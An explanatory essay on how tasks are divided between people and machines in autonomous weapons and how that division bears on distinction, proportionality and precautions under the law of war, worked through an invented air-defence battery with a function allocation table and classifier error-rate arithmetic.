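# Dividing tasks between people and autonomous weapons: performance requirements under the law of war

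## What function allocation is and what the law of war requires

Function allocation is the design decision about which tasks people perform and which tasks machines perform when they work as a team. The term comes from human factors, the branch of engineering concerned with how people use technical systems. Engineers have worked on the problem for about seventy-five years, mostly in aviation and nuclear power. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, points out that a machine is rarely both required to do all the work and able to do it. Most work is therefore divided between people and machines, which makes function allocation necessary.

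Weapons that choose their own targets also raise the problem of dividing tasks between people and machines. Designers, commanders, operators and the machine share the work of finding a target, judging it, firing and stopping, and the result must comply with the law of war.

### A weapon and its team

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition, which *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats as the standard one among states, international organisations and campaigners. The definition includes weapons that an operator can watch and override, as long as they can attack without the operator. The United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts, the forum in which states discuss rules for these weapons, similarly describes a system that can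 identify, select and engage a target in its draft *Rolling text* (2025).

The definition does not require artificial intelligence. Lundgren and Wood note that it covers missiles that home on radar signals, missile interceptors and even landmines, some of them decades old. They think it is too broad for most purposes, since on a loose reading it would also cover a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda. They want each user to refine the definition to suit their purpose. The breadth causes little trouble when dividing up tasks, because the analysis has to specify the weapon and its functions anyway.

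The Phalanx, a ship's gun, has met the definition since the US Navy first installed it in 1980, on the carrier Coral Sea, to shoot down anti-ship missiles that have got past all other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact file on the gun, it automatically searches for threats, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages them, and then assesses whether it has destroyed them. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds of shooting. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* notes that separate systems usually perform the functions from search to kill assessment, and it also lists ceasing fire among the gun's automatic functions.

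A person still decides when to activate the gun. *Last line of defense*, by the manufacturer RTX, describes control stations on the newer Block 1B version that let operators track and identify a target by eye before the gun engages it. The same gun can therefore involve two quite different divisions of tasks, depending on whether a sailor or the machine identifies the target.

An agent is any member of the team that performs functions, whether human or machine, such as the sailor at the control station or the gun's computer. A function is work the team must do to reach its goal, such as detecting a missile or ceasing fire. An agent has authority for a function when someone has assigned it to carry out that function. Responsibility means being answerable for the outcome to an organisation or a court. The agent with authority for a function is often not the one responsible for its outcome.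 In an airliner, for example, the autopilot has authority over much of the flying, while the crew remains responsible for the safety of the flight.

Lundgren and Wood object to calling a machine an "agent" because, in ethics and law, agency implies the ability to take responsibility for one's choices. The objection is fair for ordinary usage, but engineers address it by using separate terms for authority, which a machine can have, and responsibility, which it cannot.

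In an invented example, an air-defence battery protects a military base against missiles and drones. A civil air route runs close by, so airliners cross the battery's radar coverage all day. The radar and software can detect an aircraft, classify it and launch an interceptor. An operator watches the display, and a commander decides when the battery may fire. The engineers who wrote the software decided years earlier what it would treat as a threat.

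### The three duties

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight. Three of its duties apply to every attack: distinction, proportionality and precautions. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets them out more fully than any other treaty. Some states, including the United States, have never ratified the Protocol but accept the core of these duties as customary law.

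Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An airliner on its ordinary route is not a lawful target for the battery, even if its radar trace looks like something else. The Protocol also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and Lundgren and Wood single out two kinds that matter for autonomous weapons: those using a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective, and those using a weapon whose effects they cannot limit. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urges states to keep a similar clause in the draft international rules of 2026. The clause would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons where their effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited.

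Proportionality applies even when the target is plainly military. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Suppose the battery can hit a hostile drone only over a village, where the wreckage will fall on houses. Someone has to weigh the expected harm to the villagers against the damage the drone would do if it got through. The test is based on what the attacker expected from the information available at the time, so an attack is not unlawful merely because it turns out badly.

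The duty of precautions is the most practical of the three, and parts of Article 57 of the Protocol, which sets it out, resemble an engineer's list of functions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimize it, and refrain from an attack that would be disproportionate. They or others must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, and must give civilians effective warning where circumstances permit. For the battery, this could mean checking an aircraft's transponder signal against the flight schedule, keeping the firing zone away from the air route, and destroying an interceptor in flight when a late transponder reply shows that the supposed missile is a charter plane.

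All of these duties bind people and the parties they fight for. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and a person who deliberately attacks civilians commits a war crime. A weapon, whether a rifle or a missile battery, cannot breach the Protocol. The legal question is whether the people who develop, deploy and use the weapon can meet their own duties while the machine does part of the work. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) list the main arguments against letting machines select and engage targets. The first, that such weapons would be unable to comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution, is a convenient shorthand for saying that people could not meet those duties when using them.

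States took the same position in their expert group's 2018 report, which holds that people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report*. The group's 2023 report added that states must comply with the law throughout an autonomous weapon's life cycle and should limit the types of targets it can engage and the duration and scope of its operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. Much of this work happens long before anyone fires, so designers and procurement officials count as members of the team.

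The three duties do not specify who or what must do the underlying work. A commander must do everything feasible to verify a target, but Article 57 does not specify whether she does it with binoculars, a radar or a trained classifier. The central dispute over rules on human control is whether some of the work, above all weighing civilian harm, belongs to people by its nature. A new treaty could specify who or what must do each task. A United Nations transcript records that the expert group adopted its latest report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Two months later, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument whose legal force remains undecided.

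The law also sets no measurable standard for these duties, such as an acceptable rate of misidentified aircraft. Anyone who wants to test a team against the law must first define words such as "feasible" and "excessive" in measurable terms, which is itself a legal judgement.

### From the Fitts list to the whole team

Function allocation began in 1951, when the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors published a report on the future of air navigation and traffic control. The report contains eleven statements about what people and machines each do better, now known as the Fitts list, which Dickerson and colleagues reprint. People are better at detecting very faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly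 and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many different things at once.

Read literally, the list means comparing the person and the machine on each function and giving the function to whichever performs it better. On that reading, the battery's software should track the aircraft and a person should decide what they are. The procedure is easy to explain, and it stayed in use. Older and colleagues gathered practitioners' opinions in 1997 and found that the list and its variants were the most widely used allocation technique.

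The most obvious objection to Fitts's simple comparison of people and machines is that it is old. Fitts and his co-authors admitted that they could not foresee future machines, and machines now recognise faces and reason from examples. Dickerson and colleagues doubt that the comparison still has a role, because some systems match or outperform people at tasks once thought uniquely human.

Nehemiah Jordan made a deeper objection in 1963, which new technology does not affect. He accepted every fact on the list but rejected the comparison between people and machines. He argued that once engineers describe a person in the terms they use for a machine, they can always eventually build a machine that does better, so the method leads them to remove the person from the system. He thought that people and machines complement each other and that ranking them obscures this. Sidney Dekker and David Woods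 added in 2002 that a machine never simply takes a person's place. A sailor who used to track targets and now supervises a tracking computer has a new job and can make new kinds of mistakes.

Fitts and his co-authors anticipated part of this. They urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when one broke down. By 1962 Fitts was calling the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

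Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how machines could become good team players with people, instead of which tasks to give to each. This advice is hard to act on because an engineer still has to decide whether to automate tracking, and after a wrong shot an investigator will want to know which person or machine was supposed to check the target. Thomas Sheridan complained in 2004 that nobody had yet defined human-machine cooperation in usable terms.

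### The five requirements

Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, aerospace engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, kept the old question and changed what counts as a good answer to it. In *Requirements for effective function allocation* (2014) they judge the team as a whole. They separate taskwork, the work of the mission itself, from teamwork, the extra work of coordinating the agents who share it. Every way of dividing the taskwork creates its own teamwork: if the battery's software classifies aircraft and the operator approves each launch, the software has to present its finding and the operator has to read it, and neither job would exist if one agent did both. Their five requirements, in plain words, are these:

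1. Each agent can perform every single function that it receives.
2. Each agent can perform its whole set of functions together, under realistic conditions.
3. The team can make the division work with a reasonable amount of teamwork.
4. The division supports the dynamics of the work, meaning its pace, its interruptions and the way one action triggers another.
5. The division results from deliberate design decisions.

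Feigh and Pritchett derived the five requirements from a critical review of earlier research, much of it about aircraft cockpits. They examined how divisions of work had failed in operation, traced the problems to their causes, and argued for what any sound division would need. Any allocation should meet all five requirements, but Feigh and Pritchett did not propose a method for finding the best one, and they assumed that no single allocation would suit every kind of operation. If the battery's division of work fails a requirement, it has a defect that needs fixing, but the requirements can't be used to choose between two divisions that meet all five.

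Unlike the others, which concern how well the team performs, the fifth concerns how the designers divided the tasks. It targets a habit that the engineer Robert Bailey named leftover allocation in 1982, in which designers automate whatever the technology permits and leave people with the rest, whether or not it makes a sensible job.

Lessons from the cockpit about human performance should carry over best to weapons, because operators of a missile battery tire, lose track of what is happening and get overloaded much as pilots do. The operating environments are less alike, because enemies try to deceive a weapon's sensors, a problem that autopilots do not face.

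### Into the weapons debate

Marc Canellas and Rachel Haga, who worked at the research centre that Pritchett directed, brought the requirements into the weapons debate with *Toward meaningful human control of autonomous weapons systems through function allocation* (2015), which they presented at an engineering conference in Dublin. They developed the idea in a magazine article in 2016.

By then, states had held three annual expert meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that covers such weapons, and had made little progress. Canellas and Haga blamed the lack of a shared technical language. Some delegates tried to define autonomy and considered only the machine, while others called for meaningful human control and considered only the person. Meaningful human control requires that people keep enough information about an attack, and enough influence over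 it, to make the required judgements and answer for them. Canellas and Haga proposed describing people and machines as a team instead. A later article, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, also treats the dispute over human control as a question of how to allocate roles.

They called the five requirements performance-based rather than ethics-based, meaning that the requirements do not prescribe whether or when a person must take part. If the team's goal is to uphold the law of war, any division of tasks that achieves the goal is acceptable, from a weapon with no operator to one with a person in every phase. A battery that fires by itself could in principle meet the requirements, while one that fires only when its operator presses a button can fail them if the operator has four seconds (an invented figure) and no view of the air route.

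Unlike a performance requirement, an ethical constraint forbids an allocation or an action on moral grounds, regardless of the team's measured performance. Canellas and Haga saw no conflict between the two kinds of rule. If states decided that only people may engage targets, designers would treat that rule as fixed and apply the five requirements to the team it allows.

They counted this neutrality as an advantage, and for an engineer it is one. Someone who believes that the law itself requires a person to weigh the civilian harm will be less satisfied, because on that view a team in which no person does so has already failed, and a test that lets it pass on its results is not neutral.

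## Listing the functions and who answers for each

The five requirements apply to functions and to the agents assigned to them, so a designer has to start by listing both. The list also has to show who answers for each function, because the law of war binds people even when a machine performs the function.

### The functions of an attack

For an expert meeting in 2014, the ICRC defined autonomous weapons by their independence in four "critical functions", which *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control* lists as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. This list is enough to settle which weapons a meeting will discuss, but it is too short for checking compliance because it omits the weighing of civilian harm and the duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

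A list that covers the three duties needs about eight functions. The team detects an object and identifies it. Someone judges whether attacking it would be lawful, and someone decides to attack. The team then launches a weapon, monitors the engagement, calls it off if necessary and assesses the result. The functions are listed in this order only for convenience, since in real engagements the team skips some steps and returns to earlier ones.

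Distinction depends mainly on identification. A crew that mistakes an airliner for a bomber will fire at civilians even if it does everything else carefully. Proportionality depends on the judgement of lawfulness. The duty of precautions covers more of the listed functions, from detecting an object to calling off the attack. Some weapons, such as ordinary artillery shells, cannot be stopped once they are in flight. Using them is not automatically a breach, because the law requires only feasible precautions, but the crew cannot correct a mistaken identification after firing.

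### Two static tools

Engineers have two simple tools for drawing up and using such a list. Both are static, meaning they describe the division of work without reference to timing or circumstances.

The abstraction hierarchy describes the same work at several levels, from the purpose of the mission at the top to single actions at the bottom. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed it while studying how people run industrial plants. The reason for each entry appears above it, and the means of achieving it appear below. In Canellas and Haga's example, ensuring the safety of a convoy is a goal near the top, and managing the decision to engage is a task lower down.

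For the air-defence battery, the top level would contain two purposes: protecting the base and leaving civil aviation unharmed. The next level would list what the team must monitor to achieve both, such as the accuracy of its identifications and its stock of interceptors. Further down are general functions like identifying aircraft, and the bottom level contains actions like comparing a transponder reply with the flight schedule. A list of firing steps would miss the function of telling civil air traffic control that the battery is active, but working down from the second purpose reveals it. This function serves the duty to give effective warning. The hierarchy also exposes conflicts. Both purposes depend on identification, but the slow checking that protects airliners delays the fast firing that protects the base.

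The function allocation form is a table with a row for each function and an entry for the agent that performs it. If the form also records responsibility, readers can see where one agent performs a function and another answers for it.

### The battery's form

The base in the invented example is a naval port. A classifier, software that sorts radar tracks into types, flags some tracks as hostile. In the battery's review mode, the operator reviews each flagged track, the commander decides whether to attack it, and a launch computer then picks the moment to fire an interceptor. The operator can destroy an interceptor in flight. The battery also has an automatic mode, which the commander can switch on when many missiles arrive at once. The launch computer then attacks every flagged track unless the operator stops it. The battery is an autonomous weapon only in automatic mode.

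Crews of real air-defence systems have faced the danger in this example. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of such systems and their operators' role in targeting, examines the destruction of three airliners: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

The battery's form in review mode might look like this. All the entries are invented. The last column lists whom the armed force would hold to account under its own rules, which a court might not follow.

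| Function | Legal duty it serves | Authority | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect objects in the air | Precautions: gather the information needed to verify a target | Radar software | Operator |
| Identify each track | Distinction, and the precaution of verifying the target | Classifier | Operator |
| Judge lawfulness | Proportionality | Commander | Commander |
| Decide to attack | Precautions: choose means that spare civilians, or refrain | Commander | Commander |
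| Launch | Distinction: direct the attack at the chosen target | Launch computer | Commander |
| Monitor the engagement | Precautions: notice when the facts change | Operator | Operator |
| Call off the attack | Precautions: cancel or suspend | Operator | Commander |
| Assess the result | Precautions in the next attack | Radar software | Commander |

Authority and responsibility belong to different agents in five of the eight rows: detecting, identifying, launching, calling off and assessing. In automatic mode, the launch computer also takes over the decision to attack, so the two are split in six rows.

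A machine cannot be responsible for anything, so every row in which a machine has authority is a mismatch by definition, and the number of mismatches rises with each function that the designers automate. Four of the five mismatches in review mode are of this kind. The fifth, over calling off an attack, is between two people, and it is minor as long as the commander sits beside the operator and can give an order.

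A designer learns more by checking, for each mismatched row, whether the responsible person can see what the other agent is doing and change it in time. Detection probably causes little trouble, since nobody expects the operator to find missiles without radar. Identification is a much bigger problem. If the display shows "hostile" without the speed, height and transponder data behind it, the operator answers for a finding he cannot check.

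The commander judges lawfulness in both modes, so the entry in the form is the same, but the judgement she makes is different. In review mode, she weighs the likely harm from one interceptor aimed at one track, and she can see the day's air traffic as she decides. In automatic mode, she has to judge a whole series of attacks before any track appears, when she can foresee them only in outline. Because a single row hides this difference, a careful designer would split it into a judgement made in advance and a judgement made for each attack.

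The form also leaves out people whose work ended before the battery reached the port, such as the engineers who wrote the classifier and the official who accepted it. *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?*, an article from West Point's law-of-war centre, the Lieber Institute, describes the operator as a latecomer to the interaction with the weapon and argues that an operator can influence the weapon only as far as its design allows. Adding rows for the design work would show that the engineers have authority over much of the identification, but in many projects the matching entry for responsibility would start out blank.

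### Answering for another agent's work

The operator who answers for the classifier's findings can either accept each finding and take the blame when one is wrong, or repeat the classifier's work himself, which he may not have the time or the data to do. Engineers call this the responsibility-authority double-bind. Some writers call the person caught in it a "moral crumple zone", because he absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

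Pritchett and her colleagues studied the problem in airliners. They wrote out several ways of dividing the work between the crew and the automatic systems and counted the mismatches in each. They then simulated the divisions on a computer in different circumstances to compare the crew's workload. The simulations matter because the easiest way to remove a mismatch is to hand the function back to a person, who may already have too much to do.

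Canellas and Haga applied the method to weapons, using an example military scenario to show that a mismatch between authority and responsibility can persist there too. They drew a general rule from the engineering literature that nobody should decide who is responsible for an outcome without considering who had authority over the function that produced it. This rule is sound for designers, but as law it would go too far if it excused everyone who lacked direct authority, because commanders rightly answer for much that they delegate.

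### The responsibility gap

Critics of autonomous weapons go further and claim that nobody would be responsible for some unlawful deaths. Amoroso and Tamburrini list this accountability gap, which others call a responsibility gap, as their second argument against such weapons. Suppose the battery destroys a charter plane in automatic mode. The operator had no time to intervene, the commander relied on a classifier that had passed its tests, and the engineers had no planes of that type in their data. Each of them can blame another, and the machine cannot be held responsible.

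Most states at the UN expert meetings were confident that they could build a framework to assign responsibility. The philosopher Vincent Müller argued instead that people already live with responsibility gaps in civilian life, and that the sensible aim is to narrow them. No other technology meets the standard that someone must be responsible in every case. A bridge can collapse even though its designers, builders and inspectors all took due care, and the usual response is to change the building code.

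Müller's argument defeats the claim that any gap makes a weapon unacceptable. It is weaker against critics who distinguish an accident from an attack. A bridge collapse is an accident, but a battery fires in order to destroy, so they may reasonably want a higher standard for deliberate force than for construction. Filling in the form cannot settle how much higher that standard should be, because that is a moral question.

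The form can help narrow the gap between authority and responsibility, as Müller recommends. A designer can give more authority to the person who is responsible, for example by letting the operator block a launch. The armed force can also move responsibility towards the people with real influence, for example by making the official who accepted the classifier answer for its known weaknesses. Both remedies depend on honest entries. An organisation can write "operator" in every empty space, which closes the gaps on paper but leaves the operator in a double-bind. Canellas and Haga warned of this danger in 2016, describing weapons with only a façade of human control, whose operators would answer for actions that nobody could expect them to control.

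### Three classes of weapon and two definitions of control

Canellas and Haga used the form mainly to compare rules written in ordinary prose. They compared the US military's weapon classes with two definitions of meaningful human control. The comparison was worth making because, as *A Meaningful Floor for Meaningful Human Control* points out, states, supporters of a ban and sceptics of a ban broadly agree that all weapons should be subject to such control but have reached no consensus on what it requires.

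The weapon classes come from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Besides autonomous weapons in the usual sense, it defines human-supervised autonomous weapons, which are designed to let an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The battery would be semi-autonomous in review mode and human-supervised in automatic mode.

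The three classes differ only in who has authority. People remain responsible in all three, because the directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to follow the law of war. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, pointed out that this would make commanders and operators responsible for compliance. Classes that give the machine more authority therefore create more mismatches between authority and responsibility.

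The two definitions of control came from organisations that wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons. One was Article 36, a British group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews. Its head, Richard Moyes, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, according to an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. The other was the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a network of experts that is unrelated to the Red Cross.

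Article 36 and ICRAC word their requirements differently, and the differences are hard to interpret. Article 36 wanted the operator to have "adequate contextual information" and required a positive action by a person to start an attack. ICRAC wanted the operator to have "full contextual and situational awareness", enough time for deliberation and a means of suspending an attack quickly, and it required "active cognitive participation in the attack". It is unclear whether an operator who reads a display and presses a button has met both standards, one or neither.

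Canellas and Haga rewrote the two definitions and the three US classes as lists of functions, with an agent assigned to each function. They concluded that all three classes would become illegal if the law of war adopted either definition. They traced this to one function, engaging targets, which both definitions assign to a person but all three classes, on their reading, assign to the weapon.

The directive's wording supports them for two of the classes. Autonomous and human-supervised weapons can both engage without an operator's input, and an operator's power to interrupt is weaker than a requirement that the operator act. Gubrud, writing for ICRAC within a week of the directive's release, also noted that the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous, and approved of this as the cautious choice.

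The semi-autonomous class does not fit the finding. The directive allows these weapons to find, track and identify potential targets, draw an operator's attention to them, choose when to fire and home in on the target, but only if people keep control of the decision to select targets for engagement. Its glossary defines target selection as determining that a target is to be engaged, so a person makes the decision to attack. An operator who selects a ship and launches a homing missile at it has taken the positive action that Article 36 asked for.

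The finding holds for semi-autonomous weapons only if "engaging" means physically firing and guiding the weapon, both of which a semi-autonomous weapon may do. But on that reading the definitions would outlaw practically every homing missile, which is hard to reconcile with Article 36's demand for an action that starts the attack. Canellas and Haga themselves observed in 2016 that the proposed rules would prohibit many weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. They took this as evidence of bad drafting, and they were partly right, but some of the conflict arises because they chose one broad function where the directive separates selecting from firing.

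ICRAC's definition does rule out some semi-autonomous weapons, for a different reason. The directive classes "fire and forget" missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous. If the crew cannot redirect or destroy such a missile in flight, they cannot suspend the attack. The conflict is then in the row for calling off an attack, and adding a self-destruct link to the missile might remove the conflict.

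Even the operator's control over target selection is weaker than the definition suggests. An operator may select a group, such as a column of tanks, and let the weapon choose which vehicle to attack. For missiles that find their target after launch, the directive relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the seeker will detect only the targets the operator chose. If a ferry sails into the search area, the missile may home in on it even though nobody selected it.

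Article 36's definition therefore conflicts with two of the three classes, and ICRAC's conflicts with those two and part of the third. The form was still useful because it reduced pages of disputed prose to one function, engaging targets, so anyone with the directive can find where the argument goes wrong.

A more basic objection to the comparison comes from the essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, whose author helped develop the concept of meaningful human control. In that author's view, the concept refers to a set of processes and rules, not to physical control over a weapon, so the rules under which the whole team works matter more than the name in the row for engaging targets. The form can accommodate this view if it has rows for setting the rules of engagement and approving the area of operation. Neither a list of firing steps nor a single row for "engaging" includes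 these functions.

The US classes remain in force with small changes of wording. The 2023 revision of the directive, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), replaces "human operator" with "operator". The new text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also describes making a weapon's interface understandable by clearly indicating which actions the operators must perform and which the system will perform. Such an interface would put part of the function allocation form on the operator's screen.

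### Why one level of autonomy is not enough

A single grade for a weapon's autonomy would be much easier to regulate than a table of functions, because a treaty could ban weapons above some level. Engineers have tried to grade automation this way for decades. The most famous scale, associated with Thomas Sheridan, has ten levels, from a machine that gives no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. Carmakers use a similar scale for self-driving cars.

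One weapon can be at several levels of autonomy at once. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) separates four functions of a weapon: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. Precision-guided munitions move and trigger by themselves, and some also navigate, but a person chooses the target. The Samsung SGR-1, a sentry gun, finds targets by itself with motion detectors, but its other three functions are not autonomous. A lawyer could not assess distinction from an average of the four, because distinction depends on targeting far more than on mobility.

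A level also describes the machine but not the rest of the team. Two batteries might both launch automatically unless the operator objects, and so have the same level. If only one operator can destroy an interceptor in flight, that crew has a much better chance of sparing an airliner. The level does not record who answers for the result either.

Even a form that names a person beside each function can mislead. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a statement by the US delegation to the UN expert group that an operator who only presses a button by reflex, approving whatever the weapon recommends, exercises little judgement, if any. The form would list that operator as having authority for the decision, so someone still has to check whether the operator can carry out the assigned function.

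In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged that levels of autonomy had been unproductive for planning research. Canellas and Haga proposed describing the whole team of people and machines instead. This suits designers, but diplomats have to decide which weapons a treaty covers before anyone has described a particular team, so they need a rough definition of the machine.

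### How much detail belongs in the law

Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, objected to putting this kind of detail into law. She was criticising a proposal by the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz to describe autonomy along three separate dimensions: the command relationship between person and machine, the machine's complexity, and the type of decision it takes over. Crootof accepted that such gradations may be extremely useful in research and development, but she found them confusing and "unnecessarily precise" in a legal document about weapons that might use lethal force independently. She would presumably object more strongly to an eight-row table with two columns of agents.

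Canellas and Haga replied that the precision is necessary because accidents with automated systems show that well-meant designs can cause serious harm. Someone has to turn a phrase like "adequate contextual information" into a display of specific data. If the law does not, each government or manufacturer will, probably in different ways. A manufacturer acting in bad faith could follow the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose. In *Framing Human-Automation Regulation*, a 2017 paper for a conference at Yale Law School, Canellas, Miller and colleagues extended the argument to automated systems in general and called for lawyers, ethicists and technologists to work on such rules together.

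The two sides are partly discussing different parts of a legal text. Crootof is persuasive about the clause that defines which weapons a treaty covers, which has to be short enough for many states to accept and broad enough to cover later generations of weapons. For the clauses that impose duties, Canellas and Haga make a persuasive case, since a state cannot test a weapon against the word "meaningful".

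Civil aviation has handled the same difficulty by putting states' general obligations in the 1944 Chicago Convention and the detailed standards in technical annexes, which an international body can amend without renegotiating the treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise state the duty in general terms and require each state to produce a function allocation form for every weapon it fields, without prescribing the form's rows. States would probably resist showing one another the completed forms, because knowing who can stop an attack, and how, would help an enemy.

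## Checking that each agent can perform each function

Once the form names an agent for every function, a designer can check the entries one at a time. The first of the five requirements is that each agent must be able to perform each function it receives. This check does not consider the agent's other work. The allocation fails if the classifier cannot tell a charter plane from a cruise missile, or if the operator cannot do so from the data on his display.

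### Two ways of assigning functions

Designers often assign functions by comparing the agents one function at a time, as in the Fitts list. Modern versions of the list are similar. For example, Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, pair human adaptability, intuition and creativity with the computing power and precision of machines. Such pairings are a reasonable place to start, but they describe people and machines in general, and a designer needs to know what the specific operator and classifier can do.

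A comparison also only ranks the agents. Suppose that at night the classifier identifies 70% of small drones correctly and the operator 60% (both figures are invented). The classifier is more accurate, but it may still be too inaccurate to use beside an air route. The first requirement sets a minimum standard that the chosen agent has to meet. If neither agent meets it, the designers need better sensors, more time for each decision or a narrower mission.

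The other common method is leftover allocation, which gives people whatever the designers could not automate. Engineers can most easily automate standard work under well-defined conditions, because they can write rules or collect training data for it. People then handle the unusual cases and must also notice when a case has become unusual. In the battery's automatic mode, the operator's main task is to watch the launch computer attack flagged tracks and step in when it is about to hit the wrong one.

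People do this kind of watching badly. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted in 1983 that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. In a 1996 study by Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman, many participants missed the only failure of an automated system. Leftover allocation therefore tends to violate the first requirement on the human side of the form. Designers have usually tested the machine's functions, but they gave the operator his functions because nothing else could perform them, and that doesn't show that he can.

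In 1951, Fitts and his co-authors suggested the opposite arrangement, in which machines monitor people. The battery's software could do some of this monitoring by sounding an alarm whenever the operator is about to approve an attack on a track that matches a scheduled flight. Comparing every track with a timetable is repetitive work that a computer can do without fatigue.

### Stating a capability so that it can be tested

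A usable statement of what a machine can do names the function, the conditions under which its performance was measured, the rates of false positives and false negatives, and the limits beyond which nobody should rely on the machine. A statement such as "the classifier can identify aircraft" is too vague to test.

An example for the battery's classifier, using invented figures, might read as follows. The classifier sorts radar tracks into hostile and not hostile within five seconds of detection. The engineers tested it on tracks 5 to 40 kilometres away, with up to 50 aircraft in view. It flags 95% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The crew should not rely on it when an enemy is jamming the radar, or for types of aircraft that were missing from its training data.

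Airliners already work with boundary conditions. Many autopilots are not rated to fly the aircraft at extreme angles, or when ice may have formed on vital sensors, and the crew has to take over. A crew can respect such a limit only if it can tell when the aircraft has reached it, which is harder with software that learns from examples. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), the roboticist Mary Cummings gives the example of a drone that labels a truck as a tank, and writes that machine vision very commonly assigns a wrong label with high confidence. The operator therefore cannot rely on a low confidence score to tell when the classifier is outside its boundary conditions. Detecting that the battery has left its boundary conditions, for instance with a separate sensor for jamming, is a separate function and needs its own row in the form.

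The operator also needs a capability statement, which would list how often he correctly rejects a false flag, what data he has on his display when he does, and how many seconds he takes. Designers tend to ask less of machines than of people. They accept a machine that works in expected conditions, but they would want to know how an officer copes with surprises before giving her the same job.

The two error rates need separate figures because flagging an airliner by mistake endangers the people aboard, while missing a missile endangers the people at the base. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If the classifier flags a track only when the evidence is very strong, it will flag fewer airliners but miss more missiles. Whoever sets that threshold decides how to divide the risk between the base and the air route. This decision has legal weight, but it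 is easy to overlook when an engineer makes it while tuning the software.

### What a flag is worth

Error rates alone do not tell the operator how far to trust a flag. That also depends on how many of the tracks are hostile in the first place, which statisticians call the base rate. Suppose the battery follows 1,000 tracks and 10 of them are hostile. With the invented error rates above, the average result would be:

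| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Not hostile | 19.8 | 970.2 | 990 |
| Total | 29.3 | 970.7 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 29.3 flagged tracks, about 32%, are hostile. The rest are airliners, friendly aircraft and other harmless objects. The classifier wrongly flags only a small share of harmless tracks, but harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones 99 to 1.

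The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = (h × s) / (h × s + (1 − h) × f)

where h is the share of tracks that are hostile, s is the share of hostile tracks that the classifier flags, and f is the share of other tracks that it flags by mistake. If 100 of the 1,000 tracks were hostile, as in a mass raid, the same classifier would be right about 84% of its flags. On the quieter day, the false-flag rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.05%, or one harmless track in 2,000, before 95% of the flags were correct.

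This classifier sorts about 980 of the 1,000 tracks correctly, which makes it 98% accurate. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, because 990 of the tracks are harmless. A single accuracy figure is therefore almost useless for judging whether a weapon's software is good enough.

Even the separate error rates are averages, so they can hide errors concentrated in one type of aircraft. If about 20 of the harmless tracks were charter planes of a type missing from the training data, and the classifier flagged all of them and no other harmless aircraft, its false-flag rate would still be 2%, but the entire risk would fall on people aboard those charter planes. Engineers can catch this only by reporting error rates for each type of aircraft and listing untested types among the boundary conditions.

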